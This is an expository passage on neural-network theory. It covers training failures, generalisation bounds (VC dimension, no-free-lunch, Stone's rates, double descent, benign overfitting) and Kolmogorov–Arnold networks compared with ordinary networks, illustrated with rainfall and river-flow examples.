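Another target function was 1 where the inputs add up to at least zero, and 0 elsewhere. Five non-zero weights are enough to approximate a jump along one input, and tilting the boundary does not make the function harder to approximate. Yet trained networks never reached more than two digits of accuracy. The small network in the existence proof needs a weight of about a million for a root-mean-square error of 0.001. Training started with weights near zero, and an Adam step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate,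 here at most 0.001, so a million steps would move a weight by at most about 1,000. A deeper network can produce a steep jump with several moderate weights, but the trained ones did not do so accurately.

The experiments do not cleanly separate optimisation error from estimation error. Most runs used single precision and stopped at a mean-square training error of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is a root-mean-square error of 0.0007, so about three digits of accuracy was the most they could achieve. Runs in double precision had a much stricter limit, equivalent to an error of about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, but still typically reached no more than four digits. When such a run met its limit, training had found one of many almost perfect fits to the samples, and the remaining error lay between the samples.

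Adcock and Dexter also narrowed the theoretical gap by proving that a certain architecture and training procedure has the same guaranteed accuracy as compressed sensing for the same number of samples. The network does this by approximating polynomials, so it is no better than compressed sensing and loses the flexibility that helped ordinary networks on the rougher targets. They tested only one type of network with one loss function, and more recent training methods may do better.

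Later work studies the "theory-to-practice gap" directly. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021) shows that a limited number of samples alone produces a gap, and *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) continues this research.

O'Dowd quantifies the gap between existence and construction for functions on a $d$-dimensional sphere that are averages of units of the form $|x \cdot y|$. An existence theorem guarantees an error of order $N^{-(d+3)/(2d)}$ with $N$ units but gives no method for finding them. A construction that calculates the output weights directly from data, without training, guarantees $N^{-2/d}$. For $d = 10$ and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, that means about 35 units for the existence theorem and 100,000 for the construction. Both are upper bounds, so a better construction may exist.

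### From existence to training and back

Some inferences between the existence of a network and the success of training are valid, but most are not:

| Premise | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| No network in the family is accurate | Training will not find an accurate one | Yes |
| An accurate network exists | Gradient descent will find one | No; it can stall even with two units |
| An accurate network exists | Some fast algorithm will find one | Not in general, unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions |
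| Gradient descent fails | No accurate network exists | No; parity is a counterexample |
| Gradient descent fails | Every fast algorithm fails | No; elimination solves parity |
| The smallest suitable network is hard to train | Larger ones are hard to train too | No; extra units or inputs can make training easy |

Textbook accounts now accept that the approximation theorems do not show whether gradient descent will find the right parameters (Berzal, 2026, *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*).

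A modeller can partly recognise failed training from the training error, without any theorem. Squared errors are never negative, so if a network's mean-square training error is 0.5, the best network of that size can improve on it by at most 0.5 on the same records. A low training error therefore rules out a serious failure to fit the sample. A high error may be due to noise, too few units or stalled training. If training the same network again from different initial weights gives a much lower error, the earlier run had stalled. Otherwise the cause remains unknown, since every run may have stalled in the same way.

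## Generalisation: what a finite sample can settle

Even perfect training fixes the network's output only at the inputs in the records, and a universal family allows almost anything in between.

### Perfect fits that disagree

Hornik and colleagues prove their result on exact fitting by adding one step unit for each record. Suppose a river rose by 10, 20 and 40 cubic metres per second on days with 1, 2 and 4 cm of rain. One unit is always on and contributes 10. Another switches on between 1 and 2 cm and adds 10, and the last switches on between 2 and 4 cm and adds 20. With several inputs, they choose a weighted sum of the inputs that has a different value for each record, and place the steps along that sum.

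Since the switching points can lie anywhere between the records, the construction does not determine the prediction for 3 cm. Here are four networks that fit the three records exactly:

| Network | 1 cm | 2 cm | 3 cm | 4 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps at 1.5 and 3.5 cm | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Steps at 1.5 and 2.5 cm | 10 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ plus a spike | 10 | 20 | 1,030 | 40 |

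The spike is $1000\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-4)]$. Changing the 1,000 to another number can produce any prediction for 3 cm. All four networks have zero training error, so training error gives no reason to prefer one of them. Most hydrologists would choose the straight line because of what they know about rivers.

Poggio and Girosi compare learning to filling in a look-up table. The examples supply some entries, and generalising means estimating the others. They give a telephone directory as a table that nobody can complete this way, because knowing a thousand names and numbers does not help with a new subscriber's number. Estimation needs some regularity in the target, and smoothness is the weakest kind they consider useful.

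### When every target is equally likely

No-free-lunch theorems extend this point to all learning methods. David Wolpert published the best known of them in 1996. Three yes-or-no inputs have eight combinations and therefore 256 possible yes-or-no target functions. Suppose a modeller has seen the correct output for five of the combinations. Eight targets agree with all five, and for each unseen combination, four of the eight output "yes" and four output "no". Averaged over these eight targets, any prediction for an unseen combination is right half the time, so a trained network does no better than a coin toss.

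This average gives every target equal weight, and almost all targets have no pattern. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, a complete table of outputs has 1,048,576 entries, and at most one target in $2^{48{,}576}$ has a description shorter than a million bits. Rivers are not a random draw from these targets, so a network may still forecast floods better than a coin toss. But the theorem implies that a method can beat a coin toss only on targets that suit its assumptions. Universality cannot supply such an assumption, because a universal family rules out no continuous target.

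### Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension

Statisticians can give guarantees if the family is limited. Suppose the records are independent and the loss always lies between 0 and 1. If a modeller picks a network before seeing any records, the law of large numbers brings its average loss on the records close to its true average. But training picks a network because it does well on those records, so its training error tends to be too low. A guarantee for the trained network usually has to cover every network that training might have picked. For a family of $N$ networks and $n$ records, Hoeffding's inequality gives

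$$P(\text{some training error is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2N e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For the two-unit rainfall network, $N = 2^{256}$, as in the previous section. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a 1 per cent risk of failure, the hydrologist needs about 36,500 records, or a hundred years of daily readings. If she instead tests one finished network on fresh records, then $N = 1$ and about 1,060 are enough, however large the network is. Daily flows are not independent, so both numbers are too low for a real river.

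Many networks produce the same classification of the records, so Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis counted the different classifications instead of the networks. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points, suitably placed, that the family can label in every possible way. A threshold unit with two inputs divides the plane along a line. It can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but there is no set of four points that it can label in all sixteen. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. The VC dimension of this unit is therefore 3, and with $d$ inputs it is $d+1$.

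If the VC dimension is finite, a large enough sample brings the training error of every classifier in the family close to its true error, for any target and any distribution of inputs. The required sample size grows roughly in proportion to the dimension. If the dimension is infinite, no sample size is enough for all targets and distributions.

Every universal family has infinite VC dimension, because a continuous function can take the values 1 and −1 in any pattern on any finite set of points, and a network within 1/2 of that function has the same signs at those points. This holds even for the fixed-size networks with special activation functions described two sections earlier, so a small number of units is not enough to prevent overfitting. ReLU networks of a given size have finite VC dimension, roughly the number of weights times the number of layers, up to a logarithmic factor. A single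 sample size can therefore work for every target with these networks, but not with a universal family.

A high VC dimension does not show that a particular network has overfitted, because the theory covers the worst-case target and distribution. A single threshold unit has a low VC dimension but may still fit the data badly. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, describe the sample sizes that VC arguments give for networks as prohibitively large. They thought sharper analysis might reduce these sizes somewhat, but not by much if it assumed essentially nothing about the target.

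### Networks that grow with the sample

A network of fixed size cannot approximate every target, but if its size is unlimited it can fit any noise. Hornik and his co-authors already had a solution to both problems in mind in 1989, which was to let the number of units grow slowly with the number of records. Ulf Grenander had introduced this technique as the method of sieves. White used it in 1990 to prove that networks can learn arbitrary mappings, in the sense that the error tends to zero as the sample grows, a property statisticians call consistency. Fischer (2006), in *Neural Networks*, summarises White's position: there is essentially no hope of learning the target completely from a finite sample, but more data can make the approximation increasingly accurate.

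Geman and his co-authors outline why this works. Let $F$ be the networks with $m$ units, $f_n$ the one that best fits the $n$ records, and $f^*_F$ the one with the smallest true error $E$. Write $\hat E$ for the average loss on the records. With enough records, $\hat E$ is within some small $\delta$ of $E$ for every network in $F$ at once, and so

$$E(f_n) \le \hat E(f_n) + \delta \le \hat E(f^*_F) + \delta \le E(f^*_F) + 2\delta.$$

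The middle step holds because no network in $F$ fits the records better than $f_n$. The estimation error is therefore at most $2\delta$. By the universal approximation theorem, the approximation error tends to zero as $m$ grows. The estimation error also tends to zero if $m$ grows slowly enough for $\delta$ to tend to zero.

The approximation theorem is essential to this argument, because without it the networks might converge to something other than the target. The argument also assumes that training finds $f_n$, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt.

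Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators*, give an explicit speed limit for logistic units whose output weights have a bounded total size. If the network has $p = m(d+2)+1$ parameters, then $p \ln p$ must become negligible compared with $n$. A hydrologist with three inputs could use $\sqrt n$ units:

| Records | Units | Parameters | $p \ln p / n$ |
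|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 51 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 501 | 0.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5,001 | 0.04 |

With a fixed bound on the output weights, the networks are dense only in a class of smoother functions. For the networks to approximate every continuous target arbitrarily well, the bound must also grow with the sample size, as it does in White's theorem.

Consistency concerns the network's output, not its weights. Shen and colleagues consider a target that is a single unit, $a\,\sigma(wx)$, and a network with two units. The network reproduces the target exactly if the second unit has an output weight of zero, or if both units have input weight $w$ and their output weights sum to $a$. No amount of data can distinguish between these solutions, so a modeller should not interpret the individual weights.

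The limit on how fast the number of units may grow applies only in the long run. A rule of $1{,}000\sqrt n$ units also satisfies it, but would give a hydrologist with one year of daily records about 19,000 units. A method that predicts zero until it has a billion records and then fits sensible networks is also consistent. Geman and colleagues accordingly find such theorems of little use for choosing the size of a network when the training set is fixed.

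No analysis could give a useful error bound for all continuous targets at a fixed sample size. If the records lie at hundredths of the rainfall range, the target $\sin(100\pi x)$ is zero at all of them, and the records would be the same if the target were zero everywhere. Luc Devroye proved a general version for classification in 1982. For every learning method and every sample size, there is a problem that some classifier solves perfectly but the method solves hardly better than by guessing.

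Modellers often choose a network's size by cross-validation. They leave out one record or a group of records, fit the network to the rest, measure the error on what they left out, and repeat for other records and sizes. Geman and his co-authors say the results are often strikingly effective, although the theory behind the method was much weaker than the theory of consistency.

### What smoothness saves

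Useful rates require an assumption about the target. In 1982, Charles Stone showed that if a target with $d$ inputs has $p$ well-behaved derivatives, the best error that any method can guarantee from $n$ noisy records is of the order

$$n^{-p/(2p+d)}.$$

To see where the formula comes from, suppose we divide the unit cube into cells of side $h$ and fit a polynomial of degree less than $p$ in each. The polynomial misses the target by about $h^p$. Each cell contains about $nh^d$ records, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 leaves an error of about $1/\sqrt{nh^d}$. Smaller cells reduce the first error and increase the second. The two are equal when $h = n^{-1/(2p+d)}$, which gives Stone's rate.

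Poggio and Girosi calculate how many examples an error of 0.05 takes. The number of cells follows from the same formulas:

| Inputs | Derivatives | Cells | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.2 million | 1.28 billion |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 10 | no limit | 1 | 400 |

Each cell needs 400 examples, because $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, but 400 examples cannot determine the 92,378 coefficients of a degree-nine polynomial in ten variables. The rate leaves out a constant that depends on $p$ and $d$, so 8,000 examples would not be enough for ten inputs with this method. Poggio and Girosi's broader conclusion still holds, that with ten or more inputs and no other knowledge of the target, a modeller has to assume a great deal of smoothness. For three inputs and two derivatives, the formula gives about 36,000 examples, which is again about a hundred years of daily records.

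*Convergence Rates for Single Hidden Layer Feedforward Networks* proves that the error of a certain class of networks falls at a rate close to $n^{-1/2}$ if the target has many derivatives. Stone's rate approaches the same limit as the target becomes smoother.

For targets with a moderate Barron constant, a rough count is more favourable. Suppose that the constant, the radius of the inputs and the noise variance are all 1, and that the estimation error is about the number of parameters divided by the number of records, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The mean-square error with $m$ units is then about

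$$\frac{4}{m} + \frac{m(d+2)}{n}.$$

With ten inputs, a root-mean-square error of 0.05 needs about 3,200 units and 31 million records. That is still a lot of records, but it is about a fortieth of the 1.28 billion needed for two derivatives. The number of records also grows in proportion to $d+2$ instead of exponentially.

### From noisy digits to random labels

Geman and his co-authors measured the trade-off on 1,200 images of handwritten digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. They made the task harder by flipping each pixel between black and white with a probability of 20 per cent. They trained networks on 50 different samples of 200 images and split the error on other images into bias, which is the error of the average prediction, and variance, which measures how much the prediction depends on the sample.

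With four hidden units, the total error was lowest after about 100 training passes, then rose even though the fit to the training images kept improving. Larger networks mostly had less bias and more variance, though the variance dipped again for the largest ones, which the paper attributed to incomplete training. The best result corresponded to an error rate of roughly 40 per cent.

They concluded that general-purpose networks could not learn difficult perceptual tasks from raw data with training sets of reasonable size, and that success would depend on building the right assumptions into the network. Networks now read ordinary handwriting from raw pixels, so the forecast was too pessimistic, but the advice to build in assumptions was better. Convolutional networks, for many years the standard choice for images, apply the same units at every position, so they do not have to learn each shape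 again wherever it appears.

By 2017, successful image networks had many more parameters than training examples. Chiyuan Zhang and four co-authors tested whether such networks could memorise their training data. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and a network with about 1.65 million parameters. With the correct labels, the network correctly classified all the training images and about 86 per cent of new ones, or 89 per cent if training also used randomly cropped copies. When they replaced every label with a random one, the same network, trained in the same way, again reached 100 per cent on the training images but only about 10 per cent on new ones, which is chance level. On ImageNet, a larger network learned more than 95 per cent of some 1.2 million random labels from a thousand classes.

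This result ruled out the popular explanation that the networks generalised because they could not memorise. It also showed that a guarantee covering every network in the family and every possible labelling cannot explain a gap of 14 percentage points or less on the real labels, because it must also allow for the gap of 90 points on random ones. The family, the training method and the number of images were the same in both cases, so an explanation has to take into account the labels and which of the many perfect fits training finds.

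Zhang and co-authors also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can fit any $n$ records with $d$ inputs using only $2n+d$ weights. A year of daily records with three inputs each would take 733 weights, compared with 1,825 if each of the 365 units had its own input weights. The number is lower because all the units share the same input weights, much as the steps in the 1989 proof lie along a single direction.

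### Perfect fits that do little harm

In the first section, a staircase with a hundred steps fitted a hundred noisy readings exactly and doubled the error on new days. Another exact fit adds almost no error. It is the five-step staircase from the same example with a spike added at each reading, 0.0001 wide and just tall enough to reach it. The spikes cover only 1 per cent of the rainfall range, so they add about 0.1 to the mean-square error, bringing it to 3.2, compared with 36 for the hundred steps. Inside the spikes, however, the predictions are still off by about 6.

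The damage from fitting noisy data perfectly depends on how far the influence of each noisy reading spreads. In 2020, Peter Bartlett and three co-authors worked out the conditions under which a perfect fit is harmless in linear regression, which they called benign overfitting. Roughly, a few high-variance directions in the data must carry the signal, and the noise must be able to spread over very many low-variance ones.

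A related discovery is double descent, which Mikhail Belkin and three co-authors described in 2019. As the number of parameters increases, the error on new data first falls and then rises, as the classical trade-off predicts. It peaks where the model can only just fit the training data, then falls again.

Linear regression with 100 records and noise of variance 1 shows the peak. The inputs are independent and normally distributed, and where several models fit exactly, the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. The part of the error that comes from noise is then $p/(99-p)$ for fewer than 99 inputs and $100/(p-101)$ for more than 101:

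| Inputs $p$ | 20 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from noise | 0.25 | 10 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Near 100 inputs, there is hardly any choice between models that fit the data exactly, and matching the noise can take huge weights. With 1,000 inputs, many models fit exactly, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly across them. But it also shrinks the signal. When all the inputs are equally strong, as here, it misses 90 per cent of the signal's variance on average. More parameters really help only if the signal is concentrated in the strong input directions.

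Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same peak in deep image networks in 2019, especially when some labels were wrong. It appeared when they widened the network and also when they trained it for longer. Near the peak, adding training examples could make the network worse. A well-chosen penalty on large weights can remove the peak.

### Which fit training finds

In linear regression, gradient descent that starts from zero favours small weights, even without a penalty on large ones. Suppose there is one record and two weights, and a perfect fit requires $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. Every gradient is a multiple of $(1, 2)$, so training moves along that direction from zero and stops at $(1, 2)$. The weights $(5, 0)$ fit just as well, but their squares add up to 25, compared with 5 for $(1, 2)$.

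The same model can also be written with $w_1 = u_1^2$ and $w_2 = u_2^2$, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ trained from equal, very small values. Each weight then grows at a rate proportional to its size, and $w_2$ grows twice as fast relative to its size. $w_2$ gets close to 2.5 while $w_1$ is still tiny, so training ends near $(0, 2.5)$. The two versions can represent the same functions with non-negative weights, and they have the same record and loss, but they make different predictions for new inputs. An approximation theorem does not distinguish between them, because it concerns only which functions a family contains.

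Researchers call such a preference the implicit bias of training. Daniel Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that when a linear classifier is trained on data that a plane can separate, gradient descent on the usual loss tends towards the plane with the widest margin on either side. Similar theorems hold for some deep networks, but only under restrictive conditions.

Guarantees have also improved because they can now apply to the network that training found instead of the whole family. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy trained a network to divide handwritten digits into two groups. They looked for weights that would still fit the data after random noise was added to them. Such weights need only a rough description, which has the same effect as a much smaller $N$ in Hoeffding's inequality. Their network had hundreds of thousands of weights, too many for VC theory to give a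 meaningful guarantee. They guaranteed an error of at most about 16 per cent, while the actual error was about 3 per cent.

There is still no complete explanation of how high-capacity models avoid the failures that naive complexity measures predict. Zhao lists this as an organising question of the field, and notes that bounds covering a whole family of models can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their data exactly. O'Dowd likewise describes the distance between the best fit to the data and the best model in the family as an active area of research.

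### Small networks that need enormous samples

The sample can be too small even if the target is itself a small network and the records contain no noise. Julius Berner, Philipp Grohs and Felix Voigtlaender proved in 2022 that the number of samples needed for a small uniform error can grow exponentially with both the number of inputs and the number of layers.

A simple spike shows why. For a point $c$ in the unit cube, let

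$$B(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - 2\sum_{i=1}^{d} |x_i - c_i|\Big).$$

Each absolute value takes two ReLU units. The function $B$ is 1 at $c$ and zero outside a cube of side 1 around it. Another unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2B - 1)$, keeps the height at 1 and halves the width. After three such units, the spike fits into a cube of side 1/8. With ten inputs, the whole network has 24 units and no weight larger than 2.

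The ten-dimensional unit cube contains $8^{10}$, or about 1.07 billion, of these small cubes. Suppose a modeller has a billion samples and the output is zero in all of them. At least one small cube contains no sample, so the target may be zero everywhere or have a spike there. Whatever a model predicts at the top of the spike, it is off by at least a half for one of these two targets. Better training cannot help, because the samples are the same in both cases. One more layer makes the spike half as wide and multiplies the number of samples needed by 1,024.

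Limiting the target's steepness does not remove the exponential growth. The spike $\mathrm{ReLU}(h - \sum_i |x_i - c_i|)$ changes by no more than the total change in its inputs, and a network with ten inputs needs only 21 units to compute it. The spike has height $h$ and fits into a cube of side $2h$, so halving the error a modeller can guarantee still takes 1,024 times as many samples. Grohs and Voigtlaender proved the general result in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*: however quickly networks can approximate a class of targets as their size increases, the uniform error from $n$ samples cannot in general fall faster than $n^{-1/d}$.

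Average error is much easier to control. The spike of height 1 occupies less than a billionth of the cube, so a model that predicts zero everywhere has a root-mean-square error below 0.00004. But because the spike occupies so little of the cube, a test on held-out data would almost certainly miss it. A hydrologist whose model must be right about every possible storm cannot confirm that it is with such a test, and needs a physical reason to believe that the river has no such spikes.

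## Kolmogorov-Arnold networks: an architecture taken from the theorem

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) have an assumption about the target built into their architecture, namely that smooth one-variable functions and addition are enough to describe it compactly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed them in *KAN* as an alternative to ordinary networks and took the layout from Kolmogorov's formula. KANs are therefore a practical test of whether a theorem about exact representation can support a design.

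Most earlier networks based on the theorem kept its single hidden layer of $2n+1$ nodes. Igelnik and Parikh's network already used splines, and *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) points out that splines had also served as trainable activation functions. Liu and colleagues mainly added depth, modern training methods and many experiments.

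### Trainable functions on the connections

In a KAN, each connection has its own trainable function of one variable instead of a weight, and the nodes only add their inputs. The function is a spline, usually made of cubic pieces that join smoothly at a grid of points. A cubic spline with $G$ intervals has $G+3$ trainable coefficients, each of which affects only a few neighbouring intervals. Liu and colleagues add a fixed smooth curve to each spline, which makes training easier.

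A list of layer sizes gives the shape of a KAN. Kolmogorov's layout for the hydrologist's three inputs is [3, 7, 1]. With five intervals per function, its 28 functions have 224 coefficients in total, about as many parameters as an ordinary network with 45 hidden units. Liu and colleagues treat the inner functions as one layer and the outer functions as another, so they can stack any number of layers of any width.

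A KAN's grid can also be refined during training by fitting a finer spline to each trained one by least squares. Training then continues from the finer splines, instead of starting from scratch with a larger network. In a test with the target $\exp(\sin(\pi x) + y^2)$ and 1,000 training points, the grid of a [2, 5, 1] KAN was refined from 3 intervals to 1,000. The training error fell after nearly every refinement, but the test error was lowest at about 50 intervals and then rose. A [2, 1, 1] KAN, which matches the structure of this target exactly, reached a lower test error and overfitted only on finer grids than the [2, 5, 1] KAN did.

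### A KAN for multiplication

Liu and colleagues trained a [2, 5, 1] KAN on the product $xy$ and removed the nodes that contributed little, which left a [2, 2, 1] KAN with six functions. This network computes $xy$ using the identity $2xy = (x+y)^2 - (x^2+y^2)$. One hidden node adds $x$ and $y$, and the other adds $x^2$ and $y^2$. The outer functions are $t^2/2$ and $-t/2$, respectively. For $x = 0.3$ and $y = 0.5$, the node values are 0.8 and 0.34, and the output is $0.32 - 0.17 = 0.15$. Cubic splines represent all six functions exactly, even on the coarsest grid.

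These inner functions suit the product because it is symmetric. The nodes hold the same two numbers for $(0.5, 0.3)$ as for $(0.3, 0.5)$, so no outer functions could produce $x - y$ from them, and a KAN for $x - y$ has to learn different inner functions. Kolmogorov's inner functions work for both targets, but they are rough.

| | Kolmogorov's formula | KAN |
|---|---|---|
| One-variable functions | Continuous, but the inner ones cannot all be continuously differentiable | Splines, usually smooth |
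| Hidden layers | One | Any number |
| Nodes in a hidden layer | $2n+1$ | Any number |
| Inner functions | The same for every target | Learned for each target |
| Fit | Exact for every continuous target | Usually approximate |

### A theorem with a demanding premise

Liu and colleagues prove an approximation theorem for this design. Suppose that the target is exactly equal to a KAN of some shape whose functions all have $k+1$ continuous derivatives. Then splines of degree $k$ on $G$ intervals can replace those functions with a uniform error of at most

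$$C\,G^{-(k+1)},$$

where $C$ depends on the target and its representation but not on $G$. The proof replaces one layer at a time. Each replacement causes a small error of this order, the later layers magnify it by a limited factor, and the errors add up.

With cubic splines, doubling the number of intervals divides the bound by 16, however many inputs there are. One of their test functions has 100 inputs:

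$$f(x) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \sin^2\frac{\pi x_i}{2}\right).$$

A [100, 1, 1] KAN represents it with 101 smooth functions, so with ten intervals per function it needs 1,313 coefficients. A table with ten cells per input would have $10^{100}$ entries. The constant $C$ may still grow with the number of inputs, and Liu and colleagues leave that question to later work.

Kolmogorov's theorem guarantees a representation of shape $[n, 2n+1, 1]$, but its outer functions may be very rough, and this result requires a smooth representation. By the earlier parameter count, the outer functions for a general Lipschitz target with ten inputs can be no smoother than functions that change by $\delta^{1/10}$ over a distance $\delta$. The spline error for such a function falls only like $G^{-1/10}$, so halving it takes 1,024 times as many intervals.

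Extra layers help with some targets. Liu and colleagues give the example

$$\exp\!\big(\sin(x_1^2 + x_2^2) + \sin(x_3^2 + x_4^2)\big),$$

which is a smooth KAN of shape [4, 2, 1, 1] but may have no smooth representation with one hidden layer. Depth cannot help with all targets, however. By Vitushkin's theorem of 1954, some functions of ten variables with four derivatives cannot be built from one-variable functions with four derivatives, whatever the shape. Liu and colleagues accept that KANs cannot escape the curse of dimensionality in general. They argue that most functions in science are smooth and have a sparse structure, which is an assumption about science rather than a consequence of Kolmogorov's theorem.

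Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, calculated what the general case costs. They consider all targets with $d$ inputs whose values and derivatives up to order $s$ stay between −1 and 1. A spline KAN of any depth that can approximate every such target to within $\varepsilon$ needs at least

$$c\left(\frac{\varepsilon_0}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d/(4s)}$$

coefficients, where neither $c$ nor the threshold $\varepsilon_0$ depends on $d$. With one derivative and an error of $\varepsilon_0/16$, the bound is $c\,2^d$, so it doubles with every additional input.

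Their proof converts the KAN into an ordinary network. A cubic spline is a weighted sum of shifted copies of $(\max\{0, z\})^3$, so a network with this activation function can reproduce the KAN exactly. The number of weights it needs is at most proportional to the square of the number in the KAN. A bound on the network's VC dimension then limits how many patterns of small bumps it can reproduce. Ni and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Yixuan Wang and co-authors that KANs with straight-line splines can reproduce any ReLU network on a bounded region, which makes KANs universal approximators because ReLU networks are.

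*On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (2025) extends the approximation theorem to learning from noisy data. According to Ni and colleagues, the exponent in its error bound does not depend on the number of inputs, but the target must again be representable with smooth one-variable functions. This could greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Ignoring constants, learning one function of one variable with two derivatives to a root-mean-square error of 0.05 takes about 1,800 examples, compared with the 1.28 billion for a general function of ten variables. But the bound applies to the KAN that fits the sample best, which training may not find.

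### Accuracy for a given number of parameters

Liu and colleagues first tested five functions known to have smooth representations, including $xy$ and the function of 100 inputs. The KANs' error fell almost as fast as the inverse fourth power of the number of parameters, the rate the theorem predicts. Ordinary networks improved more slowly and soon levelled off. Both kinds of network were trained with the same basic method, and Liu and colleagues left comparisons using more advanced methods for later.

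They then fitted 15 special functions of two variables, such as Bessel functions, without knowing the right network shape in advance. The best KAN was more accurate than the best ordinary network on all 15, but by very different margins. The KAN's error was 0.00005 against 0.017 on one Legendre function, and 0.0093 against 0.0107 on one Bessel function. On 27 formulas from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, the two types were about equal on average. The ordinary networks were only five units wide in this test, yet they had a lower error than all three kinds of KAN on nine of the formulas.

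The choice of comparison network also affected the best-known result, which came from a test on knots. The networks had to predict a knot's signature, which is a whole number, from 17 of its other properties. A KAN with about 200 parameters was right in 81.6 per cent of cases, while an earlier DeepMind network with 300,000 parameters had reached 78 per cent. Soon afterwards, a group at Georgia Tech found that an ordinary network with 60 parameters could reach 80 per cent, so DeepMind's network had been far larger than the task required.

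*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared KANs with ordinary networks that had equal numbers of parameters or arithmetic operations. With equal parameters, KANs did better on seven of eight formulas taken from the original paper. Ordinary networks did better on six of eight general machine-learning datasets, on all eight image datasets and on both audio datasets. Yu and colleagues also tested the claim that KANs forget less because new data change a spline only locally. Liu and colleagues had shown this for a function of one variable. But when the networks were trained on handwritten digits in three stages, the KANs ended with zero accuracy on the digits from the first two stages. An ordinary network with 400,000 parameters still got 74 and 65 per cent of them right.

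Ni and colleagues varied the structure of the target function. In one set of tests, the target was calculated by taking several weighted sums, each of some of 16 inputs, then squaring them and adding the results. When each weighted sum contained a single input, KANs were far more accurate than ordinary networks at moderate sizes. When the weighted sums combined several inputs, this lead shrank sharply, and at the smallest size ordinary networks were generally more accurate. At the largest size, KANs were more accurate on all of these targets.

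In their tests on handwritten digits, however, KANs did worse than ordinary networks. With at most 5,000 parameters, ordinary networks classified 87.5 per cent of new images correctly and KANs 54.8 per cent. With at most 500,000, the figures were 98.6 and 97.3 per cent. At that size, ordinary networks could also memorise completely random labels, while KANs fitted only 19.4 per cent of them. Poor memorisation is not a fault in itself, but it shows that a spline coefficient is more useful than an ordinary weight only for some targets.

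### Time and computing power

By the formulas of Yu and colleagues, a KAN connection with a cubic spline on five intervals has 11 trainable numbers and takes about 262 arithmetic operations, compared with one weight and two operations for an ordinary connection. When the networks used equal numbers of operations, the KANs' lead on the eight formulas almost disappeared. Liu and colleagues themselves reported that KANs typically took ten times as long to train.

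*Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) found similar computational demands on 12 classification datasets. The KANs had roughly 16 times as many parameters as the ordinary networks and took more than 30 seconds to train on every dataset, while the ordinary networks rarely took more than five. The KANs often took over 100 milliseconds to make predictions, compared with about three for the ordinary networks.

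A KAN can still take less computation overall if it needs far fewer connections. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best KAN was much smaller than the best ordinary network and trained significantly faster, but it was slightly but consistently less accurate. When the researchers shrank the ordinary network to a similar size, it was typically a little worse than the KAN.

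### Reading a formula from the network

A user can plot every function in a small KAN and try to recognise it. For $\exp(\sin(\pi x) + y^2)$, Liu and colleagues recovered the exact formula by removing unneeded nodes, replacing the splines with a sine, a square and an exponential, and training the remaining constants. They also used a KAN to find a compact form of Einstein's rule for adding velocities, $(u+v)/(1+uv)$, in units where the speed of light is 1. The KAN needed one hidden layer because the rule equals $\tanh(\operatorname{artanh} u + \operatorname{artanh} v)$, where physicists call $\operatorname{artanh} u$ and $\operatorname{artanh} v$ rapidities. Two velocities of 0.5 have rapidities of about 0.549 each, which sum to about 1.099, and the hyperbolic tangent of that sum is 0.8.

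The knot data were harder to summarise. Mathematicians had a short formula, a ratio of simple polynomials in three of the properties, that was right in 83.1 per cent of cases. The simplest formula from a KAN was right in 62.6 per cent. Another reached 84.0 per cent, but it was a long, unreadable combination of sines, tangents, arctangents and exponentials. Liu and colleagues got a formula close to the mathematicians' one, with 82.8 per cent, only when they assumed a ratio of polynomials. They also searched the data for other relations and found three, all already known.

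So KANs are easier to inspect than ordinary networks when they are small and the target has a short formula. A [17, 1, 14] KAN has 31 curves to look at, while one with two hidden layers of 100 nodes each has more than 10,000.

### Scientific computing

Researchers have used KANs most eagerly to solve differential equations, where the network has to satisfy a known equation instead of fitting measurements. Liu and colleagues used a KAN with about 100 parameters to solve a Poisson equation on a square, with a mean-square error of $10^{-7}$, while an ordinary network with about 10,000 parameters had an error of $10^{-5}$. The true solution was $\sin(\pi x)\sin(\pi y^2)$, and Liu and colleagues concede that such a short formula may have given the KAN an unfair advantage.

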